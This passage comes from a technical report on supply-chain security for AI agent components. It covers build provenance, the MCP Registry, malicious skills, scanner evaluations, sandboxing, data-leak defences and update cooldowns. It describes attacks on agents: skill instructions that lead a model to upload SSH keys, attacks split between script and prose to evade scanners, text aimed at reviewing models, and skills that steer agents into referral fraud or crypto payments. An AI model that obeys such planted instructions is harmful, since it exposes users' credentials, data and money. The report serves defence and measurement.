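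A statement identifies its file only by digest; the file name is optional. If a statement lists several digests for one file, matching any one of them is enough. A client that accepts both SHA-1 and SHA-256 would therefore accept a file that matches only the SHA-1 digest, so it should ignore SHA-1 for files that need protection against collisions.

### The build levels of SLSA

A provenance claim is worth more the harder it is to falsify. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades that difficulty. In the current version, 1.2, its Build track has levels 0 to 3. Older papers refer to four levels because SLSA had a single track numbered 1 to 4 before version 1.0.

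| Build level | What a successful check proves | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Everything |
| L1 | "Someone supplied a description of how this package was built." | Forging the description, which is trivial |
| L2 | "This hosted build service signed the description." | Interference during the build |
| L3 | "This build service signed the description, and it keeps builds apart and its signing key out of their reach." | Harmful source code, or a flaw in the build service |

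SLSA doesn't cover publishers who deliberately make malicious software. It grades each package separately from its dependencies, so an accounts server at L3 can include a PDF library at L0. Version 1.2 adds a Source Track for evidence about how a commit was made, such as whether the project enforced reviews.

### One MCP server from commit to client

Suppose Example Firm publishes version 1.4.0 of its accounts server through GitHub, npm and the official MCP Registry, and a client checks everything it can.

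| Step | What happens | Attacker who fails | Attacker who succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | A maintainer merges a change after a colleague has reviewed it | An outsider, or one dishonest maintainer | Someone whose harmful change gets past the reviewer |
| Build | GitHub's build service makes the package from that commit | Malware on the maintainer's laptop that alters finished packages | Someone who gets code into the build |
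| Attestation | The workflow uses Sigstore to sign a statement with the digest, repository and commit | Someone who builds a package elsewhere and uploads it with a stolen npm token | Someone who can run code inside the real workflow |
| npm | npm stores the package and its attestation | Someone without publishing rights | Someone who publishes under a similar name |
| MCP Registry | The registry links the server's name to the package | Someone who claims Example Firm's name | Someone with a plausible name of their own |
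| Client | The client checks the digest, signature, log entry, repository and workflow | A mirror that swaps the file | Anyone who succeeded at the commit or build step |

Unless the client requires provenance from Example Firm's repository, the thief with the npm token can succeed by uploading a package without any attestation. This matters for MCP servers because Model Context Protocol's sample workflow still stores an npm token as a secret, even though it can log in to the MCP Registry without one.

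The registry checks whether a publisher may use a server's name. To publish `io.github.example-firm/accounts`, someone has to log in to GitHub as `example-firm` or run a build in one of its repositories, according to the MCP Registry's description. An npm package must also contain the server's registry name in a field called `mcpName`, according to Model Context Protocol. A stranger therefore can't list Example Firm's package as their own server. But the developer of postmark-mcp could have passed these checks, because he controlled his account and his package.

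Sources disagree about the registry's rules for remote servers' addresses. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry doesn't verify that the publisher controls the server's address. StackOne, a company that sells integrations for agents, writes that a server named after a domain must run on that domain or a subdomain. Even the stricter rule would connect the name only to an address, not to any particular code.

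### Valid provenance on malware

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malware with valid provenance through the release pipeline of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries. In six minutes they released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, as InfoQ (2026) summarises from TanStack's own account. They hadn't stolen a password. Unit 42 reconstructs the attack as follows:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's repository. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with access to the repository's build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
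2. The code saved 1.1 GB of altered packages in the cache, under the label that the release workflow would look up. The attacker could calculate this label from the project's public lock file.
3. Eight hours later, a maintainer made an ordinary change. The release workflow loaded the altered packages and ran the attacker's programs.
4. Those programs read the workflow's OIDC token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The project's tests failed and the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the malicious packages were already out.

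The attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a client that checked for the expected repository and workflow would have accepted the malware. By the end of the day, the worm had spread to 169 npm packages, including the official TypeScript client of the AI company Mistral, with 373 malicious versions in total. An MCP server that depended on one of these packages could have installed a malicious version at its next rebuild.

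Unit 42 says the packages had valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA (2026) disputes this, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. SLSA has its own reputation to defend, but its specification supports its position. At Level 3, one build must not be able to poison another's cache, and a build's own steps must not be able to reach the signing secrets. The attack needed both cache poisoning and access to those secrets. A valid signature doesn't show which level a build service meets, so a client needs a list of services that someone has assessed.

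Developers on GitHub currently reach L3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls the shared one. L3 also would not have stopped the first step of the attack, which could have exposed other credentials too.

An attack three weeks later had a similar result. According to Unit 42, on 1 June someone took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and pushed malicious commits to several repositories without review. The company's own workflows then built at least 32 infected packages and attached valid provenance. Better isolation between builds wouldn't have helped, because the build service correctly built what was in the repository. A client that also required evidence of a review, which the Source Track makes possible, would have had reason to reject these packages. White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise* describes a third case,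 from July, in which a project's own pipeline again signed and published an attacker's code.

Other evidence could have exposed both attacks. The TanStack workflow runs that published malware ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for failed runs that still publish packages would have gone off within minutes. In the Red Hat case, one file grew from about 200 KB to 4.29 MB. Independent rebuilding, in which a second party builds the same commit on its own machines and compares the results, would also have helped against the TanStack attack, because the poisoned cache on the first machine would have made the results differ. The Red Hat results would have matched because the malware was in the source.

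The TanStack attack also showed that a familiar repository name and a full 40-digit commit identifier fix the bytes but don't prove that the repository's owners accepted them. The infected packages fetched their malware from `tanstack/router` at a full commit identifier, but that commit existed only in the attacker's fork (a personal copy of the repository). GitHub stores the commits of a repository and its forks together and shows them under the original address. A reviewer of a plugin catalogue should therefore check that the commit belongs to one of the project's own branches.

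### Which records exist, and which ones agents check

Most agent components can have some kind of signed record, but installers rarely require one. Both npx and uvx run packages that lack provenance without warning. Users can check a project's installed packages with `npm audit signatures`, but they have to run that command separately. Docker also runs unsigned images unless an administrator has set a rule against it.

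Skills give users less to check. In February 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace did not require skills to be signed before publication, according to *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026). Aun and colleagues mention that signed skill catalogues exist, but a user who copies a skill folder from a repository bypasses any catalogue.

For models and adapters, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a model-signing tool that computes a digest for every file in a model's folder and signs the list, either with an ordinary key or through Sigstore. The signature proves that the signer approved exactly this set of files. One signature can therefore cover both an adapter's weights and the configuration file that contains its α. It doesn't cover the base model unless that is in the folder too. The PEFT library loads both signed and unsigned adapters.

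| Component | Record that can exist | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server from npm or PyPI | Signed build provenance | The launcher runs packages that have none |
| MCP server as a container image | Signature and provenance for the image's digest | Docker runs unsigned images |
| Entry in the MCP Registry | Proof of control over the name | The registry checks at publication; a plain npx line never consults it |
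| Claude Code plugin | Commit or digest in the catalogue | Claude Code compares the commit since version 2.1.179, but this doesn't identify a signer |
| Skill copied from a repository | Signed commit or signed catalogue | Copying the folder checks nothing |
| Model adapter | Signed list of the folder's files | The loader doesn't ask for a signature |

The MCP Registry's name checks are the most consistent of these, because the registry applies them to every publisher. According to its FAQ, the registry leaves malware scanning to the package registries.

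A server with 69 packages could come with several attestations for each, which would be a lot for an agent program to check. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary. A party the user trusts, perhaps the company's security team or a marketplace, checks all the attestations against its rules and signs one statement of the outcome. The agent program then has to verify only that statement. Its user depends on the verifier's rules, and a verifier that required only a valid signature from the expected workflow would have passed the TanStack malware.

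### What a bill of materials adds

When someone announces that a package has been compromised, a company first has to find out whether it has that package. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, with their versions and often their digests. SLSA compares an SBOM to a food ingredient label, and compares its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label believable.

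On the evening of 11 May, an administrator with such a list for every agent could have searched the lists for the 84 TanStack versions. Without them, the administrator would have had to inspect each machine, because the settings file might name the accounts server but not a library three levels down. A lock file holds much of the same information for one installation. A bill of materials uses a standard format such as CycloneDX, so one search can cover components from npm, PyPI and elsewhere. CycloneDX now also covers AI components, and Bhardwaj's SkillFortify tool produces lists in this format for agent skills.

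The list has to describe what is on the machine. Dependencies can change when a launcher rebuilds a server, as they did in Corelight's lab, so a list that the publisher made on release day may soon be wrong. The installer should write a new list whenever it rebuilds the server's environment, and the company should keep the old ones, because a malicious version may have been installed and replaced between two searches. Even then, the lists won't include a program that an agent downloaded on its own after reading a setup document, or the code running on a remote server.

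Knowing exactly which machines are affected can also prevent further damage. The TanStack malware left a program running that tested the stolen GitHub token once a minute and deleted the user's home folder if the token no longer worked. An administrator who immediately revoked every token could have triggered the deletion on infected machines. With a reliable list of those machines, the administrator could have removed the program before revoking any tokens.

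## What more is needed once a component is known to be authentic?

A component can be exactly what its publisher released and still be harmful, as when postmark-mcp secretly copied emails. Someone therefore has to judge what an authentic component does before installing it, and limit the damage it could do if that judgement is wrong.

### What reviewers can see in a skill

For example, a skill's SKILL.md might tell the model to find new invoices and run `upload.py`, which sends each one to an online archive at `archive.example`. A reviewer can examine this skill in four ways.

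Pattern matching searches the files for suspicious text, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. It is fast enough to scan a whole registry, but it can't tell an upload to the user's own archive from data theft, because the code for both looks the same. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) collected 115,209 public detection rules, kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable ones, and treated a match only as a lead for further analysis.

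Static analysis examines code without running it to work out what the code could do. It can trace data from the line that reads a file to the line that sends it, even across scripts, but it can't trace values that don't exist until the code runs, such as an address that the code downloads.

A language model can read a skill's instructions and compare them with the skill's stated purpose. An invoice skill has no obvious reason to collect SSH keys, for example. But the reviewing model can misjudge the text, and an attacker may have included instructions meant for that model.

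In a trial run, an agent uses the skill in a sandbox with invented invoices, while monitoring software records the agent's commands, file accesses and connections. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes running the same task with and without the skill to show whether the skill caused the harmful effect. Rewriting the code doesn't hide a theft from this test, because the software records what happens when the code runs. But the theft has to happen during the test, and an attacker can make harmful code wait for a certain document or a later date.

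Aun and colleagues tested two of these methods on 52 signed releases of MCP tools in which they had hidden malicious code. After they disguised the code, a static scan flagged only one release. A trial run of three calls flagged 28 and missed 24. They wrote these releases to challenge defences, so ordinary malware may be easier to find. All four methods can also miss content outside the component, as AIR's test skill with its changeable web page showed.

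### Why prose is harder to judge than code

Unlike a line of code, a sentence in SKILL.md has different effects depending on the model and the rest of the context, so the reviewer has to predict how another model will behave, perhaps one that doesn't exist yet.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) built the *MalSkillBench* test collection by generating malicious skills, running each one with a real coding agent in a sandbox, and keeping only those whose harmful behaviour occurred. It occurred for 94.5% of the skills with malicious code and 75.8% of those with malicious instructions. An instruction that fails in one trial may succeed with another model, so a clean run is weaker evidence of safety for instructions than for code. If an instruction has a one-in-five chance of working in each run, the probability that three independent runs all look clean is 0.8³, or about 51%.

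Guo and colleagues tested 12 detectors on the finished collection, which has 4,000 harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones, including 3,214 that were generated and 703 from public sources. The strongest detector designed for skills caught 98.4% of the malicious code but did far worse on malicious instructions. Older tools were no substitute, because malware scanners for software packages and filters for prompt injection each examine only half of a skill, either its code or its instructions, and one of these tools flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

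An attacker can evade a code scanner and a text filter, even when they are used together, by splitting the attack between the script and the instructions. The instructions might ask the agent to prepare an ordinary-looking file, and the script might then use that file for something harmful. Neither part has to look malicious alone, so the reviewer needs to understand how they work together.

A scanner's measured performance also depends on which skills it is tested on. Two accounts had published 81% of the malicious skills from public sources, and most of them used the same trick, a fake required program. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the full collection but at the top when Guo and colleagues counted only the public skills. Its recall, the share of malicious skills it detected, differed by up to 66 percentage points between subsets. A scanner company could therefore report an impressive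 figure by testing its product on the ClawHub campaign alone.

### What a trial run adds

Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much each kind of evidence helps. Their system runs a skill in a sandbox, blocks dangerous actions such as sending out credentials, and records what it blocked. A language model then assesses this record along with the skill's files and the matches from the detection rules. If the agent reports that it refused to send a password, the system checks whether the skill requested one, because the agent may have come up with the idea itself.

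They tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills not used to develop it. Their main measure was F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. F1 was 0.70 when the model had only the skill's content, 0.85 when it also had the sandbox evidence, and 0.89 when the rule matches were added as well.

| Scanner | Malicious skills found | False alarms among 60 harmless skills |
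|---|---|---|
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, default settings | 91% | 33 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner with a small language model | 85% | 40 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' full system | 85% | 5 |

The comparison with Cisco doesn't show which part of the new system made the difference, because the two systems also use different models. The trial runs probably helped, since they had the largest effect in the researchers' own system.

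Even five false alarms per 60 harmless skills would be a heavy burden for a large registry. If a registry held 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, the system would catch about 85 of the malicious ones. It would also flag 9,900 × 5/60 = 825 harmless ones, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Because the test included only 60 harmless skills, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 18%.

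### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

ClawHub checks skills with several scanners. VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines on the files, a static scanner looks for risky code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to assess what a skill asks an agent to do. ClawScan, the registry's automated review, combines their results with information about the publisher and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the scanners' results for the latest versions of 67,453 public skills, as of 31 May 2026.

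| Scanner | Skills flagged, out of 67,453 | Flagged among the 206 that ClawScan rated malicious |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 (72.8%) |
| Static scanner | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 (12.6%) |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 (6.8%) |

The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values between 0.045 and 0.082.

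These figures make the disagreement look somewhat greater than it is, because SkillSpector flags so many more skills than the others. It flagged 79% of the skills that the static scanner flagged (3,511 of 4,434), compared with the 49% expected by chance. Even if it had flagged all 4,434, the overlap would have been only 13.5% and kappa about 0.14. Comparing VirusTotal with the static scanner is fairer, because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They flagged 586 of the same skills, more than the 343 expected by chance but only about one in nine of VirusTotal's flags.

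Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what each scanner examines. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware in files and is little help in spotting a skill that requests too much access. SkillSpector looks for that kind of risk but can miss malware in a bundled file, which probably explains much of its low figure among the malicious skills. However, Koc and colleagues count a missing result as no flag, and 1,247 skills had no usable SkillSpector result, so SkillSpector may never have assessed some of the 206.

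The study can't show which scanner is right, because it has no human ground truth. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the ClawScan ratings, and Koc and colleagues call them "silver" labels for this reason. The ratings also depend partly on the scanners' results, so VirusTotal's 72.8% isn't an independent measure of its accuracy. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, though they don't claim that SkillSpector is the better scanner.

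A flag often points to a real risk that the user may be willing to accept. SkillSpector gave a score of 100 to a skill that copies the user's meeting notes to local files through an existing login. ClawScan rated the same skill clean because its behavior matches its description. A well-known OpenClaw maintainer's remote control for Roku televisions was rated suspicious because it also accepted commands through Telegram, a feature that was barely disclosed. A browser tool that promoted ways around bot detection was rated malicious, although the person installing it might not be the victim.

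ClawScan rated 25,504 skills suspicious, meaning someone should review them before trusting them. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 4,250 hours. Koc and colleagues consider trial runs the most accurate source of evidence, but resource-intensive for a registry of this size.

### Five harmful skills that passed ClawHub's screening

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five skills on ClawHub that this screening had missed. ClawHub relied mainly on VirusTotal and ClawScan in that period, and it announced its partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June.

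- Two skills, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. Their setup instructions led to a program that steals data from Macs. Unit 42 recognised the same structure that more than 300 skills had used in the first ClawHub campaign, yet one of the two had passed the registry's audit and the other had no verdict.
- `omnicogg` delivered Atomic Stealer, the same malware as in the first campaign. One of its files was larger than many scanners accept. JFrog, another security company, had reported the skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.
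- `money-radar` gave advice on banks, brokers and currency exchanges. It fetched its recommendations from the publisher's server and told the agent always to use the publisher's referral links, so the publisher earned money from the advice and could change it at any time.
- `letssendit` had agents pay cryptocurrency into the publisher's wallet to launch a new token together. The publisher could buy the token at the lowest price before the agents got any, and sell once outside buyers had raised the price.

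Better screening rules could have caught the first three, for example by treating a file too large to scan as unchecked. The last two are harder to catch because they contain no conventional malware. A referral link is legitimate if the user knows about it, and a program may be meant to make payments. To recognise the fraud, a reviewer has to ask who benefits from the instructions.

Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so a rate of missed skills can't be calculated from the five. Its parent company also sells products that detect such skills. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them and banned the accounts. Unit 42 recommends checking the publisher, reading every source file line by line, and comparing the skill's network connections with its documentation. Comparing connections would have worked for the TradingView skills, but less well for `money-radar`, which needed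 a source of product data anyway.

### A formal check of declared capabilities

Scanners look for signs of harm and can always miss one. With SkillFortify, Bhardwaj tries to prove the narrower claim that a skill uses no more access than its author has declared.

SkillFortify distinguishes eight resources, including files, the network, the shell and databases. For each one, a skill can have the access level NONE, READ, WRITE or ADMIN, in ascending order. The program infers the levels from the skill's files. A web address implies at least READ for the network, and a request that uploads data implies WRITE. It then checks for every resource r that

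inferred(r) ≤ declared(r).

For the invoice archive, the comparison might look like this:

```
resource     declared   inferred
files        READ       READ
network      READ       WRITE      violation
shell        WRITE      WRITE
```

Under SkillFortify's theorem, if there is no violation, no run of the skill will exceed the declared levels. The proof requires that the inferred level is never too low. This holds for the operations that SkillFortify extracts from the files, such as commands, web addresses and blocks of code. These don't include commands that a script assembles while running, and the theorem doesn't cover what a model might do after reading the skill's prose.

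Access within the declared levels can also be harmful. The author of the invoice skill can remove the violation by declaring WRITE for the network, and the skill will then pass the check whether `archive.example` belongs to the user or to a thief. postmark-mcp could have passed the same way, since a tool for sending email has to send data over the network.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It detected 250 of the 270 malicious skills (92.59%) and raised no false alarms. The 20 it missed included all eight cases of dependency confusion (a public package with the same name as a company's internal one) and four of the eight skills with names misleadingly similar to those of genuine packages. SkillFortify can't detect these from the files alone because that requires comparing the names with a list of genuine packages.

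The result is little evidence for the theorem, since pattern matching alone found all 250 skills and an additional data-flow analysis found no others. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and sees the value of the formal part in its guarantee. The absence of false alarms may not carry over to real skills, because Bhardwaj generated the harmless half of the collection without suspicious behaviour, whereas real skills often run commands and contact servers. The theorem doesn't guarantee a low false alarm rate, because a method that never underestimates a skill's access will sometimes overestimate it.

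Bhardwaj also describes a sandbox that would check every action against the declared levels while the skill runs. So far this is only a design. The sandbox would catch the commands that SkillFortify can't detect in advance, if nothing could bypass it.

### Limiting what a component can reach

Reviewers can miss hidden code in a tool, just as detectors can miss a backdoor in an adapter. Isolation limits the damage whether or not anyone has noticed the problem. In the invoice example, an administrator could restrict the PDF skill and the accounts server in four ways:

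- Each program runs in its own process, under a separate user account or in a container, so the PDF script can't read the accounts server's memory or its saved password.
- The PDF script can read the invoice folder and nothing else. It has no access to SSH keys or browser data.
- The accounts server can connect only to the database, and the PDF script has no network connection at all.
- The accounts server logs in to the database with an account that can add rows to one table but can't delete anything or read the payroll. If someone steals the password, they get only that access.

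Existing tools can enforce much of this for MCP servers. According to Aun and colleagues, AgentBound runs a server in a container under a list of permissions written for that server. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic uses the Linux kernel to enforce rules about files, programs and network destinations, and can reapply them at each call.

The restrictions have to cover every program that can act on the component's behalf. If SKILL.md contains an instruction to upload the user's SSH keys, the model will use the agent program's own shell tool to do it, and a sandbox around the PDF script won't stop the upload. So the agent program needs its own limits. These limits are inconvenient because a coding agent is most useful when it can reach the whole project and the internet.

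### A signed tool and a permitted destination

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun and colleagues demonstrated a weakness of lists of permitted destinations. They built an MCP tool that reads scanned documents using an outside text recognition service. The tool had a valid signature and worked, but it also contained hidden code.

In the test, an agent used the tool to summarise personnel and board documents, and later to send an invoice to the recognition service. The service was allowed to see financial data but not personnel or board documents. The tool kept some material from those documents and included it in the invoice request. MCPGuard-Dynamic's strongest configurations blocked every attempt to contact an unlisted server, but the leak to the recognition service succeeded in all three trials under each of the seven configurations.

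MCPGuard-Dynamic worked as designed, since it controls where a program may connect but not what it sends in permitted requests. An attacker can benefit from such a leak if they run the permitted service or can read what arrives there. This is realistic for agent tools because a tool's publisher often runs the service it depends on. In the similar postmark-mcp case, the tool had to contact Postmark to send any email. The unwanted copies were ordinary email too, so a list that permitted only Postmark would probably not have stopped them.

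Aun and colleagues then had a language model generate more malicious variants of a signed note-reading tool. They kept the 91 that worked like the original and leaked data when no defence was active. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's server and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted destination. The list's overall success rate of 78% depends on the mix of variants, and the researchers point out that it doesn't measure how common either kind is in practice.

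### Fresh copies that hold only permitted data

Their remedy, which they call germline execution, leaves the hidden code in place and controls which data it receives. Suppose the user asks for an invoice to be compared with a salary sheet. The agent may see both documents, and the recognition service may see only the invoice. The call then goes as follows:

1. When the user installs the tool, the platform verifies its signature and starts it in a confined process that never receives any user data.
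2. At each call, a planner reads the labels on the documents, such as "finance" or "personnel", without reading their contents. It works out which documents the service and the agent may each see.
3. The platform makes a copy of the clean process and gives it only the invoice. A broker, a separate program that handles all network traffic, passes this copy's requests to the recognition service.
4. The platform makes a second copy and gives it both documents. The broker never sends this copy's requests to the service. If they are the same as the first copy's requests, it returns the stored reply, and otherwise an empty one.
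5. The second copy returns its result to the agent. The platform has already destroyed the first copy and now destroys the second.

The first copy can send only the invoice to the recognition service, because that is all it has. It can't have kept a document from an earlier call, because it started from a process that had never held one. If a tool needs to keep data between calls, the broker stores the data and gives it only to copies that are allowed to read it.

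The researchers tested each defence in 153 runs, three for each of 51 attack cases. They placed random marker values in the protected documents and looked for them in the data that reached five test servers.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| Labels on the tool's replies as well | 108 (70.6%) |
| Restricted files and destinations as well | 51 (33.3%) |
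| A new process for each call as well | 15 (9.8%) |
| One fresh copy per call, holding all the documents | 9 (5.9%) |
| Fresh copies holding only permitted data | 0 |

Ordinary measures (labels, restrictions and a restart before every call) together reduced the leaks from 114 to 15. Administrators can apply the restrictions and restarts without a new system. Using a fresh copy for each call stopped six more leaks, even though the copy held all the documents. Only the last nine required separating documents within a single call.

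Zero leaks in 153 runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the runs are three repetitions of 51 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample of all attacks, the true leak rate could still be almost 6%, and the sample isn't random because the same team wrote the attacks and the defence. The proof that a service's requests can't depend on documents it isn't allowed to see is stronger evidence.

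In the researchers' own tools, a call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took 97. Restarting the tool for every call took roughly 100 to 290 milliseconds. The delay was larger with four unmodified official MCP servers, where median times rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110. In 780 calls, the answers matched those of the unprotected servers except for clock times. A task with a language model took about two seconds with or without the defence, so most users wouldn't notice the delay.

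### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof rests on five assumptions:

- A copy can communicate only through the broker. The proof doesn't cover the timing of requests, which a tool could use as a slow signal.
- The process from which the platform makes the copies contains no user data. The broker checks for ways that data could get in and refuses tools that fail the check.
- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the signature check and the access rules all work correctly.
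- The names of functions and documents, and the arguments of a call, contain nothing secret.
- A reply from a service may contain anything that the service is allowed to see, and the system labels it accordingly.

The fourth assumption is hard to meet for an AI agent because the model writes the arguments. If the user asks whether a colleague's salary is above average, the model might put the salary into a search query, and the system would treat it as public. Someone also has to label the documents and decide who may see each label. If they label the salary sheet "finance" by mistake, the recognition service will receive it.

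The prototype runs MCP servers written in Python on Linux. It can't make copies of a remote server, so it labels the server's replies as if they may contain everything the server has ever been allowed to read. These labels prevented leaks in the tests, but they also blocked three posts by a benign remote tool, while less cautious labels blocked only one.

The guarantee also concerns services and doesn't cover what a service does with the data. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the line that the developer added to postmark-mcp. Postmark is allowed to see an email that the user sends through it, and the extra recipient that the line adds is fixed, so it doesn't depend on any secret document. A check that shows the user every recipient before an email leaves could catch the addition, provided that the list comes from the broker or the email service rather than the tool.

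The system also does not stop a harmful command that contains no secret data. A malicious accounts server could send the database a command to delete every invoice, and the system would allow it because the database is a permitted destination. The narrow database account from the earlier example would block the command, since that account can only add rows.

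## How should a pinned component be kept up to date?

A pin blocks every new release, whether it contains a password stealer or repairs a serious flaw. Many packages in one of Corelight's frozen servers were out of date from the first day. Someone therefore has to decide when to move the pin. The simplest rule is to wait a fixed time after each release, often called a cooldown, so that others can find harmful releases first.

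### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a user adopts every release w days after publication. The user avoids each harmful release that someone finds and the registry withdraws within w days. In return, each flaw that an update repairs stays open w days longer than if the user had updated at once. Over a year:

harmful releases avoided = H × F(w)

added exposure = S × w

Here H is the number of harmful releases the user would otherwise have installed, F(w) is the share of them withdrawn within w days, and S is the number of security fixes. With 12 fixes a year, a one-week wait adds a total of 84 days of exposure across all the flaws.

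F(w) is harder to estimate. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week. That puts F(7) at about 80%. But even if the attacks were a random sample, there are only ten of them, so the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Individual cases show where waiting to update helps. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) gives times for two attacks on npm, one on axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week. *CHASE* (2026) describes a PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and reached 37,100 downloads.

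| Harmful release | Time until discovery or removal | 1-day wait | 7-day wait | 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| axios | About 3 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| s1ngularity attack | About 4 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | About 8 days | Installed | Installed | Avoided |
| Paperclip clones on skills.sh | About 3 weeks | Installed | Installed | Avoided |
| Credential stealer on PyPI | More than 3 years | Installed | Installed | Installed |

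A user who waited seven days before updating would have received the harmful postmark-mcp on 24 September 2025, a day before Koi's report. The two agent components in the table stayed available much longer than the popular npm packages. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to rely on a week's wait for a little-known skill or MCP server.

How much risk waiting adds depends on how quickly the user would otherwise have updated. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt releases with security fixes. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of using Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, and 10.4 days for those that had set it up to propose every new version. A typical project in the slower group would be exposed for much less time if it waited a fixed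 seven days and then updated promptly. The projects also differ in other ways, so the bot may not account for the whole difference.

### Does waiting only work if others don't?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait rely on others to install a bad release and get hacked first. If everyone waited a week, no early victims would raise the alarm. This is partly right, but scanners can examine a release as soon as it appears, without needing a victim. Koi's software flagged postmark-mcp, for example. If everyone waited, scanners would have more time, but attacks that only show up in real use would be discovered later.

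The essay argues instead for an upload queue, in which the registry holds back each new release before distributing it. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would also protect someone who runs a quick install command outside a project, where the project's settings don't apply. Maintainers could be notified of each queued release, so a maintainer whose account had been stolen could stop a release they didn't make. These are good reasons to put the delay in the registry, but until registries do so, users can only set it themselves.

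Neither kind of delay stops malware that stays inactive until the wait is over. Datadog, which sells tools for finding compromised packages, expects patient attackers to adopt this method as cooldowns spread. Ordinary programming mistakes also get through, because they may go unnoticed for years.

### Which tools offer a minimum release age

Most major package tools for JavaScript and Python can now refuse releases younger than a set age. The dates below come from *package managers need to cool down*, and the defaults for npm, pnpm and Yarn come from *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* (Mansharof, 2026).

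| Tool | Setting available since | Default |
|---|---|---|
| npm, which includes npx | February 2026 (11.10.0) | Off |
| pnpm | September 2025 (10.16) | 1 day from version 11 |
| Yarn | September 2025 (4.10.0) | 1 day in recent versions |
| uv, which includes uvx | December 2025 (0.9.17) for relative ages such as "7 days" | Off |
| pip | January 2026 (26.0); relative ages from 26.1 | Off |
| Dependabot | July 2025 | 3 days in current versions |

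Bundler, the Ruby package tool, installs the version named in a lock file even if that version was just released, while pnpm can reject a locked version as too new. An administrator who receives a lock file from a server's maintainers should therefore check when the package versions in it were released.

Seven days is the most common delay before updating to a new release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories and found 135 that had adopted Dependabot's cooldown by the end of April 2026. Of the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. Tools seem partly responsible for the spread of that number, since warnings from security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. One repository had written `default` instead of `default-days`, so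 its setting delayed nothing. Requesting a package published that day is a useful way to test a new setting.

The survey of package tools lists no marketplace for skills or agent plugins. A company with its own Claude Code catalogue can delay updates by changing a plugin's `sha` only when the new commit is old enough. It should measure a commit's age from the day it first saw the commit, because Git lets authors set any date.

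### When an urgent fix should skip the wait

The wait should not apply when the installed version has a known flaw that an attacker could reach and a new release fixes it. A public security advisory is better evidence of this than a release note, because an attacker who has stolen the publisher's account can label malware an urgent fix. Someone should still read the changes before installing them.

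Dependabot exempts security updates from its wait automatically. But it proposes a security update only after an advisory exists, so a fix that the maintainers release without one waits like any other version. Hex, the package tool for the Elixir language, lifts the wait for a package if its locked version has an advisory or its maintainers have retired it. With npm, a user can override the setting for one command:

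```
npm install --min-release-age=0
```

This removes the waiting period for everything the command installs, including new transitive dependencies. It is safer to name only the package and version that contain the fix, then check the lock file to confirm that nothing else changed.

### Abandoned servers that agents still install

A waiting period doesn't help if a component will never have another release. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* described how agents install servers that will get no more releases, based on a study by Glow Labs, part of a security company. For example, when a developer asks for "a GitHub MCP", the agent may choose an old reference server from Anthropic, even though GitHub maintains its own.

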